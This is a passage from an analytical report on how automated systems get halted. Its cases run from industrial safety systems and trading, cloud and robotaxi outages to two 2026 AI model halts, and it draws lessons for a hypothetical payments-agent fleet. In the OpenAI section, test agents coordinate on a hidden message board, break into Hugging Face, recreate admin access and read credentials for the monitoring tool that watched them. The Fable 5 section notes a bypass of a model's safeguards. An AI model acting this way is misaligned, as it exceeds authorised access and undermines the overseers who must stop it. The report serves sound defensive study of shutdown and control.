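On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, was designed to seal the well. As a last resort, a pair of blades called the blind shear ram was meant to cut the drill pipe and close the hole.

If the rig lost its power, communication and hydraulic connections to the stack, an automatic system was supposed to close the ram without an order. Either of two control pods, one blue and one yellow, could do this alone. The system acted when contact was lost, as expiring permissions do, but it needed charged batteries, which made it an energise-to-trip design.

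The CSB reported in 2014 that both pods had wiring faults and run-down batteries. In the blue pod, a wiring fault had drained a battery and left the pod unable to close the ram. In the yellow pod, a critical valve had two redundant electrical coils, and one was wired backwards, so they opposed each other. But one coil's battery had also run down, and the CSB concluded that this cancelled out the wiring fault by letting the other coil move the valve unopposed, so the ram closed on the night of the explosion. It still failed to seal the well, because the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the reach of the blades. This account of the yellow pod isn't settled, because an earlier forensic study for the US government concluded that the ram more likely closed two days later.

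The backwards coil shows why testing duplicate parts one at a time isn't enough. Either coil alone could move the valve, so testing each separately would have found nothing wrong. The fault mattered only when both acted together, as they would in an emergency. US rules at the time didn't require a rig to test the automatic system on the seabed. Interim rules issued in October 2010 required this test as part of the first tests after a rig installs its blowout preventer there.

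The payments company's two paths could interfere in the same way. Suppose that revoking credentials makes the gate reload its settings, and that reloading opens the gate. Separate drills of the gate and the revocation tool would both pass. But if staff closed the gate in an emergency and revoked credentials a few seconds later, the gate would reopen. The company should test each path alone and then both together.

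The batteries correspond to anything the company needs only in an emergency, such as an administrator account for use when the identity service is down. Its password may have expired, or the only person who knew it may have left. Checking a battery on the seabed was difficult, but a company can easily try its emergency account every week. The buckled pipe has a less obvious equivalent. The ram met conditions that its designers hadn't allowed for, so the closest match is probably a gate that has never had to handle 5,000 agents retrying at once.

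### Triton: malware in the safety controllers

The fourth case was a deliberate attack on the protection system, unlike the accidental failures in the first three. In August 2017, safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down part of the process although there was no danger. FireEye, a security company that helped investigate, found that intruders had reached the workstation used to program the controllers and were trying to load their own code into them. The malware became known as Triton, after the Triconex controllers it targeted.

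Each controller had three processors that checked one another. When their code failed a comparison, the controller moved to its safe state and stopped the process. FireEye thought the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by mistake while preparing to do physical damage. If the intruders' code had passed the check, the controllers might have appeared to work normally while no longer protecting anything.

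One of the controllers had already tripped in June, and engineers blamed an equipment fault. As at Salem, they restarted the plant with the real cause still present. A spurious trip can be the only visible sign that someone has tampered with the safety system, which is another reason to investigate each one.

Staff had also made the attack easier by leaving the key switch on each controller in the programming position, the only position in which the controller would accept new code. FireEye advised plants to turn the key back except during planned changes, and to keep safety controllers on a separate network from the one used for normal control. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required plants to assess the security of their shutdown systems, so the attack mainly gave them a stronger reason to do so.

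Triton is the closest of the four cases to an agent fleet, because the gate and the fixed spending limit are programs that someone can rewrite. An attacker who controlled the company's deployment pipeline could change the gate, the limit and the monitor in one update. One of the company's own coding agents could do the same, perhaps only to stop the gate from blocking a task. Voting wouldn't help if all three copies received the same altered code, because they would agree with one another.

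The company can adopt two measures from the plant. A small program outside the pipeline can compare the gate's running code with the approved version every minute and stop all payments if they differ. The gate can also reject any change that a person has not approved with a hardware security key, which no agent can hold.

Neither is as strong as the switch on the controller. A cloud provider's administrators can often replace a program without touching the company's keys, and whoever can change the gate may also be able to change the program that checks it. Staff who must approve 50 updates a year may leave the key plugged in, as the plant's staff left theirs turned. The bank's spending limit is harder to tamper with because neither the company's agents nor its engineers can rewrite the bank's software.

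## Trading, cloud and robotaxi fleets that stopped or could not be stopped

Trading firms, cloud providers and robotaxi companies run many copies of the same software at once and sometimes have to stop them all. This makes them a closer match for the payments company than Salem, which had two breakers, or Deepwater Horizon, which had two control pods.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop procedure

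Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router kept trading for 45 minutes after it had filled the customers' orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

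In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once activated it. When orders with this flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. The function had originally stopped once it filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter it relied on and never retested the function. The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

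Knight had some warning. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where these came from because the account held positions from several sources. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

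The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold. Had they grown steadily, these positions would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so it could presumably have built one for the router.

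The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The old code was still there, so new orders carrying the flag triggered Power Peg on those servers too. The new code had been working, and rolling it back would have been a sensible response only if it had been at fault.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have saved it a great deal of money. The payments company needs the same rule, and shouldn't change any software until the gate is closed.

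A drill can itself cause losses, as an earlier accident at Knight shows. After a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a check to its list for future tests. The SEC criticised Knight for not asking, after such events, whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

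### OpenAI: engineers locked out of their own controls

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of computers managed with a program called Kubernetes. Engineers add and remove software through each cluster's control plane. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service across its clusters. According to the company's post-mortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the service made every computer send resource-intensive requests to the control plane at the same time. The control planes of most large clusters failed under the load.

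OpenAI's services also relied on the control plane to find one another. Stored addresses kept them running for up to 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the installation continued. Alerts reached engineers at 3:13 p.m., and by 3:16 they knew the cause. They only had to remove the monitoring service, but couldn't do that without the control plane. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they found the cause, and the last at 7:38.

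Engineers regained access by shrinking the clusters, adding capacity to the control planes and blocking network access to them to stop new requests. The payments company could face a similar lockout. If 5,000 agents keep retrying refused payments and each retry requests a new token from the identity service, the administrator trying to revoke their credentials may be unable to log in. The company could reserve some of the service's capacity for administrators. Kubernetes can rank administrators' requests above those of ordinary programs, according to an engineer writing at ahmet.im, but it is not known whether OpenAI used this feature or whether it would have helped.

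OpenAI's test of the monitoring service in a separate cluster the day before showed no problems because the overload occurred only in clusters above a certain size. A halt drill with 50 agents would miss this kind of fault too. The rollout to all clusters then took 29 minutes. By comparison, the engineer at ahmet.im usually updates one region at a time and waits 30 to 60 minutes before the next.

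After the outage, OpenAI said it would build emergency access to the control plane that works in any circumstances. It also planned to deliberately release bad changes to test whether its systems detect and reverse them.

### Google: a red button that took 30 minutes to use

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check requests against customers' quotas. In May 2025 Google added a new check and installed it region by region. This gradual rollout didn't expose the fault because the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none happened during the rollout. Willison (2025) quotes Google's admission that the new code had neither proper error handling nor a feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers turn it on gradually.

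On 12 June a policy with blank fields reached every region, and Service Control began to crash and restart worldwide. According to Google's timeline, which its customer Ventrata reproduced on a status page, engineers were working on the incident within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had a "red button" to switch off the faulty check, but it wasn't ready to roll out until about 25 minutes after the start, and the rollout finished at 40 minutes.

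The button worked, and smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all used. Recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes, according to BestHub, a technology site.

A switch like this is much faster than writing and testing a repair, but 30 of the 40 minutes came after Google's engineers knew what was wrong. Those 30 minutes would cost the payments company up to $6 million, so its drills should time the preparation of a halt as well as the halt itself.

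### Cloudflare: a kill switch that caused the outage

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were changing a filter to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, and nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned off its rules with a kill switch. Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025) describes the switch as a way to disable misbehaving rules quickly, and says its staff had used it several times before and followed the written procedure.

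Cloudflare had never used the kill switch on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. The kill switch correctly skipped the rule, but a years-old bug caused another piece of code to look for the results of the second set and fail when it found none. Within a minute, customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles were getting errors. The outage lasted about 25 minutes.

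Something similar could happen at the payments company the first time it halts only its refund agents. The gate might correctly block their payments, but if the ledger crashes when a request has no reference number, the 3,000 invoice agents would stop as well. Drills should cover every kind of agent, tool and credential, because different code may handle each.

The kill switch sent its instruction to every server within seconds. That speed is essential in an emergency, but for a routine job like turning off an unused tool, Cloudflare could have tried the instruction on a few servers first. Routine use does test a switch, though. If engineers had first disabled an "execute" rule during an attack, they would have had to deal with the attack and the outage at once. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) still strongly favours kill switches, because unexpected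 behaviour is inevitable and engineers need ways to change a system while it runs.

One of Cloudflare's remedies is for its software to return to a known good state or let traffic through without scoring it when a configuration file is corrupt. This makes sense for a filter in front of websites, where blocking everyone usually does more harm than letting some bad requests through. A payments company should instead have its payment gate refuse payments when the configuration is corrupt. Cloudflare announced in 2026 that it had finished the work that would have prevented this outage and a longer one in November 2025.

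### Cruise: a safe manoeuvre at the wrong moment

To reach a safe state, a robotaxi in trouble can usually either stop where it is or pull over out of traffic. Both can be dangerous, depending on the circumstances.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side-on collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her (Fortune, 2024). Engineers at the consultancy Exponent found that the car had also misidentified her location, its own position and which part of it had hit her (Carrier Management, 2024). Without those errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

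Any other Cruise car could have made the same mistake. In a recall document published by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise acknowledged that its software might make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, 24 days after the accident and two days after California suspended its permit.

Letting agents finish their current step is the payments company's equivalent of pulling over, and it is risky for the same reason. If nobody knows what is wrong, the company should close the gate first.

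### Waymo: too many requests for help

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at intersections or in the middle of them.

The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask Waymo to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. Waymo had introduced the checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

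Requiring human approval can thus halt agents without anyone ordering it. Suppose the payments company's agents request approval for 1% of their payments, or five a minute, and ten reviewers can each answer one request a minute. If the bank changes the format of its replies and the agents become unsure about 5% of payments, they send 25 requests a minute. After half an hour, more than 400 agents are waiting, and a new request waits about 40 minutes for an answer. Adding reviewers during the incident is difficult, and rushed reviewers may start approving everything.

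The order in which a fleet restarts can also matter. In San Francisco some robotaxis blocked others, and a commentator at Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, noted that clearing such a jam could mean moving particular cars first. This is difficult for a company that manages each car independently. Agents can also block one another, for example when one stops after locking a database record that 50 others need.

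### Wuhan: a hundred cars stopped in traffic

The largest robotaxi stoppage of 2026 happened on 31 March, when cars from Apollo Go, a service owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

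*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. The cars followed their "minimal risk" strategy and stopped where they were, some of them on ring roads. Other vehicles rear-ended several of them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours until the police arrived. Police reported no injuries.

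Expiring permissions stop agents in the same way. For most payments this is harmless, because an unpaid invoice can usually wait until morning. But suddenly stopping an agent that runs the cooling in a data centre can be dangerous, like stopping a car on a ring road. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, requires self-driving vehicles to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance safely on their own. A company could similarly give each agent that controls physical equipment a short fixed routine to follow when its permission runs out.

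Baidu also seems to have had too few staff to rescue so many cars at once. One passenger was told on screen that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, AP reported. Another, quoted by Information Age, spent more than 90 minutes among lorries on an overpass after struggling to get through to customer service. If ten crews each needed 20 minutes per car, clearing 100 cars would take more than three hours. The payments company should plan its repair staffing for a halt of the whole fleet, when all the unfinished tasks need attention at once.

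Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi permits for months and resumed issuing them in July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August.

Waymo had two further stoppages in San Francisco in 2026. In one, on 4 July, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of battery while they waited and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents. A stopped car may therefore stay safe only as long as its battery lasts.

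On 18 November a storm flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams. But this time Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The payments company could also reduce its fleet before a known risk, such as the weekend when its bank replaces its software. With 1,000 agents running instead of 5,000, a five-minute halt would cost at most $200,000.

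### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Time to stop or recover | What was left unsafe or broken | Had anyone tested the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one server | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion of unwanted positions | No, there was no procedure |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Monitoring service overloaded the control planes | 80 minutes from finding the cause to the first recovery, over four hours in all | Services down, engineers locked out | The new service passed a test in a smaller cluster; emergency access didn't exist |
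| Google Cloud, 2025 | Blank fields in a policy | 40 minutes, longer in one region | An overloaded database | Unknown |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Kill switch used on a new type of rule | 25 minutes | Errors for sites with 28% of traffic | Used before, but never on this type of rule |
| Cruise, 2023 | Software misread a collision | The car stopped, then moved again; the fleet stopped after 24 days | A pedestrian under the car | Unknown |
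| Waymo, December 2025 | Power cut and a backlog of requests | Not published | Cars blocking intersections | The checks had worked in smaller outages |
| Apollo Go, 2026 | Reported loss of the cloud connection | Cars stopped by themselves; one passenger waited almost two hours | Passengers and cars in moving traffic | Unknown |

Cloudflare's 25 minutes, the shortest time in the table, would cost the payments company up to $5 million, five times what it can afford to lose. These times are probably longer than usual, because companies rarely publish reports on 30-second halts that disrupted nobody. But all four software companies had skilled engineers working during their incidents, so a smaller company wouldn't necessarily be faster.

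Finding the cause took up little of the time in the cloud outages. OpenAI's engineers found it in about three minutes, Google's in at most ten, and Cloudflare's shortly after making the change. Knight's staff did lose time looking for the cause, but they could have disconnected the router without knowing it.

Where the record shows earlier tests or use, the conditions were generally close to the real ones but differed in one important way. OpenAI's test cluster was too small, Google's rollout never ran the faulty code, and Waymo's checks had handled only smaller outages. Running the same kinds of tests more often would not have revealed these problems. The payments company would learn more by changing one condition in each drill, such as the number of agents, the type of credential or the state of the network.

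### What operators leave out of their reports

Most of these accounts come from the companies involved, and they vary in detail. Waymo published the number of dark signals its cars had crossed, but not how many cars had stalled or how long they had waited for an answer. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how many more staff it would have needed. Baidu published even less. Its cars were back on the road by early September, but it still hadn't explained what caused the Wuhan stoppage or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

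In early communications with some regulators, Cruise said the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian but didn't mention that it had then dragged her. A law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors later interviewed 88 employees and contractors. According to Cruise, the firm concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators in the briefings of 3 October. But Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had given NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, observed that the law firm's report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but left out those at General Motors, which was also the firm's client.

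The programmer Dan Luu thinks the conduct criticised in that report is normal for technology companies, and probably more open than the conduct of most large ones. If he is right, a company that buys its agents or its gate from a technology company may hear little about earlier failures unless the contract requires the supplier to disclose them.

Even candid post-mortems can include few details about the halt itself. OpenAI's rollout continued until 3:20, seven minutes after the first alerts, and the company doesn't explain why nobody stopped it. Cloudflare declared an incident at 8:50 and reversed the change at 9:11, but didn't account for the 21 minutes in between. A regulator can obtain more, as the SEC did with Knight's 97 unread emails, but it looks for breaches of its own rules, and the SEC order leaves out how Knight finally stopped the router.

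None of these accounts gives the number of halts that worked. Cloudflare says only that it had used its kill switch "on a number of occasions". If that means ten uses, one failure suggests a failure rate of about 10%, and if it means a thousand, about 0.1%.

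## Two halts of AI models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had to stop some of their AI models in mid-2026, and the records are detailed enough to time each halt. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers because of a US government order. In July, OpenAI stopped a group of test agents that had broken into another company's systems.

### OpenAI: an alert on 27 June, a stop on 19 July

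Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. None of the agents was working for a customer.

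Researchers from two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, later reported that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. An internal package service supplied the run's agents with software, and the agents were also using it as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

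The alarm had worked and the diagnosis was broadly right, so this halt failed at the decision. More monitors wouldn't have helped, since the staff had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons. Such alarms are hard to judge during a hacking test because the test is meant to produce some suspicious activity.

On 4 July the agents overloaded the package service and it went down. Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had found and rebuilt the service. Two groups of staff had already come across the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for this response didn't know about the board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents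 reached the internet again by another route.

Staff had fixed the flaw but restarted agents that were inclined to look for other flaws. The rebuild had also wiped the message board, but the research model had trained while the board existed, and by the afternoon of 8 July its agents had made a new one. OpenAI believes that the habit came from training in which agents were supposed to collaborate. The payments company can clear its agents' notes before a restart, but this does not remove habits learned in training, because every new copy of the model has them.

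The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, while agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, and the rest of the halt took another ten days.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What could still run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The package service and the agents' access to it | The evaluations, which resumed on 7 July |
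| 19 July | ExploitGym runs in progress | New ExploitGym runs, until 20 July |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs | Other work with the same models |
| 23 July | All known work with the research model's family | At least one overlooked version |
| 25 July | Training and use of the research model and its derivatives | The overlooked version |
| 29 July | The overlooked version | – |

OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop on 25 July if the whole family had shut down by 23 July.

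### Why the stop was late and incomplete

The alert of 19 July came eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet, and by then the attack on Hugging Face was over. Wijk and colleagues found that traffic on the message board peaked on 11 July and had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July, after many runs had ended. They don't know why so many ended at the same time, but nobody had yet ordered a halt. A limit on the length of each run, like Hemingway's 50-step limit, may therefore be a useful backstop.

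OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. Paging the team also doesn't guarantee a halt, as the decision of 27 June shows.

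The version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July was a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. It had little traffic, so a search for heavily used models could easily have missed it. OpenAI controlled the models, the harness and the research environment, and still needed six days to find it. A company whose agents run on several clouds will probably have more trouble. If the payments company's gate refuses every credential that staff haven't approved, it will also stop agents that everyone has forgotten, so the company can depend less on its list of agents.

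Some access also outlasted the agents that had gained it. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. A halt that only ended the running processes would have left the accounts and storage areas in place for the next batch of agents.

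The most worrying detail for a shutdown layer is that at 14:43 on 19 July, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. That tool had raised the alert less than three hours earlier, and responders didn't begin stopping the runs for almost three more hours. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, or what the credentials would have let them do. If the agents could have silenced a sensor or falsified its data, the monitor wasn't an independent protection layer. The delay in stopping the runs gave them more time to try. The payments company should keep its monitor's credentials somewhere that no agent's server can reach.

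These agents were an unusually hard case. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the production ChatGPT harness and instructions. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary payment agents would attack their own controls. A successful prompt injection could still lead one to try, and the shared credentials and unmonitored routes that helped OpenAI's agents are probably common elsewhere.

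### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff are now expected to pause after one of the most serious alerts unless they can show that it is false. This makes sense when an unnecessary halt does much less harm than a missed one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitors behind these alerts. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If an investigator finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI is also building a program that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page. The table compares the rules, as they stood in August 2026, with the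 petrol tank's automatic trip.

| | Tank | OpenAI's evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Fuel reaches a fixed level | AI monitors judge that a serious violation is likely |
| Time allowed | Five minutes for the operator, then two for the flow to stop | A goal of 30 minutes to alert staff, then 30 minutes for them to decide |
| Nobody answers | The valve closes anyway | The agents keep running, until the new program is ready |
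| Someone wrongly dismisses the alarm | The valve closes anyway | The agents keep running |
| Restart | A person resets the valve | OpenAI plans to specify who approves it |

Whether the new rule would have changed the decision of 27 June depends on what counts as a false alert. The staff knew that the activity that day was real. If "false" means that nothing happened, they would have had to pause the run. If it also covers real activity that looked harmless, they could have made the same decision. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The run of 27 June involved at least unauthorised coordination, so a fixed list would leave less room for this mistake than a general instruction to rule out false alerts.

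Automatically ending runs when nobody answers a page would prevent only some of the human failures. If staff missed one serious page in ten and wrongly dismissed one in ten of the real alerts they answered, 19% of real alerts would lead to no pause. Ending runs when pages went unanswered would reduce this to 9%, all from wrong dismissals. An automatic pause that staff could lift would have the same 9% failure rate if they made the same mistakes, but the agents could do no harm while staff investigated. A plant trip works this way, and OpenAI describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as its end goal.

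Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the process. OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters, so a pause within an hour of the first break-in would have prevented much of the damage. The payments fleet would pay out $12 million in that hour, so halting it can't wait for a person to decide.

The trigger also matters. AI monitors can recognise a new kind of misbehaviour that a fixed limit would miss, but they may share blind spots with the agents they watch. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which raise an alarm without interpreting an agent's reasoning. The payments company could put a dummy supplier in its records that no genuine invoice mentions, and have the gate close if any agent tries to pay it. This check would need no judgement, but it wouldn't catch a misplaced decimal point.

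OpenAI's planned tools would allow halts by workload, agent or task. A halt by task would have been the most useful in July, because it would have stopped everything running ExploitGym without anyone needing to find the 1,200 agents on the message board. A halt limited to the first research model would have missed the different model that regained administrator control on 19 July. All three kinds of halt need accurate labels, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether the overlooked checkpoint had one.

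Last, OpenAI plans to specify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Its restart after the incident was much more cautious than the one on 7 July. It first paused all use of its frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access, then cleared the work one workload at a time. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI adopted these rules itself while US lawmakers were still trying to introduce a "kill switch" bill, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

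### Anthropic: an order about foreign nationals

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls on both models.

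Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also gives the 90-minute figure, citing a source familiar with Anthropic. The written order came later and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time it arrived.

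Outsiders recorded the rest of the evening. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's status notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves one from Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute until the model stopped answering.

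| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | The government demands withdrawal within 90 minutes | Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written order arrives | Anthropic |
| 8:50 p.m. | A status notice announces that Anthropic has suspended access | IsDown |
| 9:01 p.m. | Fable 5 still works for Willison | Willison |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | Pingoru |
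| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's script gets its first error | Willison |

Fable 5 was still answering at least one customer more than an hour after the notice said that access had ended. Other customers may have lost access sooner, so the script shows only that the halt wasn't complete before about 9:58, not how complete it was at any moment. A status page, like a dashboard, is a poor way to confirm a halt. A dummy payment every few seconds would show the payments company when its gate had closed.

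The cut-off came more than four and a half hours after the written order. Anthropic hasn't said how much of that time it spent on engineering. Its executives were also still talking to the administration after learning that the controls were coming, according to Axios' source. The delay therefore doesn't show how fast Anthropic could stop a model in an undisputed emergency.

### Why everyone lost access

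The order covered foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, calls this a "deemed export" and explains that it is why nationality drove the shutdown.

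Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), and the order gave it no time to build one. Blocking by location wouldn't have been enough, since it can't distinguish a French engineer in Texas from an American colleague at the next desk. Agents make the problem harder, because their requests may carry only a company's key, with no person at the keyboard to check. Anthropic could be sure of cutting off every foreign national only by cutting off all users.

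The halt was also selective by model. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, could stay available because every request already specifies a model. A halt can be only as narrow as the information available at the gate allows. Suppose a regulator orders the payments company to stop paying suppliers with owners in a certain country. If the company has never recorded who owns its suppliers, it will have to stop paying all of them until it finds out.

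### Interrupted agents and fallbacks

The withdrawal could leave tasks partly done because it removed an agent's model but not its other credentials. What happened next depended on the customer's harness. The State of AI, a website whose account is hard to check, reported that running sessions failed with errors and that new requests went to a weaker model. The second claim doesn't match Willison's test, in which a new request failed with a message recommending Opus 4.8. Perhaps Anthropic's own apps switched models while its programming interface didn't. There seems to be no public count of interrupted agents or half-done tasks.

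The best-documented fallback was for customers to read the error message and switch manually to Opus 4.8, which was still running. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had also described an automatic switch to Opus 4.8, but it was for questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, not for the model being unavailable, and Willison's request didn't trigger it.

Services built on Anthropic's had the same problem. Netlify, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to AI models. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) preserves a notice that requests for Fable 5 were failing. The notice was posted almost six and a half hours after Willison's cut-off and doesn't mention automatic rerouting. jc-aiwiki's *What's New 2026 W25* (2026), from a personal wiki, describes a Claude Code setting that lets customers list up to three fallback models. It isn't clear how many customers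 had configured it by 12 June, or whether it worked that night.

If the payments company's supplier withdraws a model, the company will probably want its agents to switch automatically to another. But if the company itself stops the model because payments are going wrong, that switch would undo the halt, which is another reason to halt at the payment gate. The company should also test the backup model on its own invoices in advance, because a weaker model may make mistakes that the current checks weren't designed to catch.

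### Restoring the models

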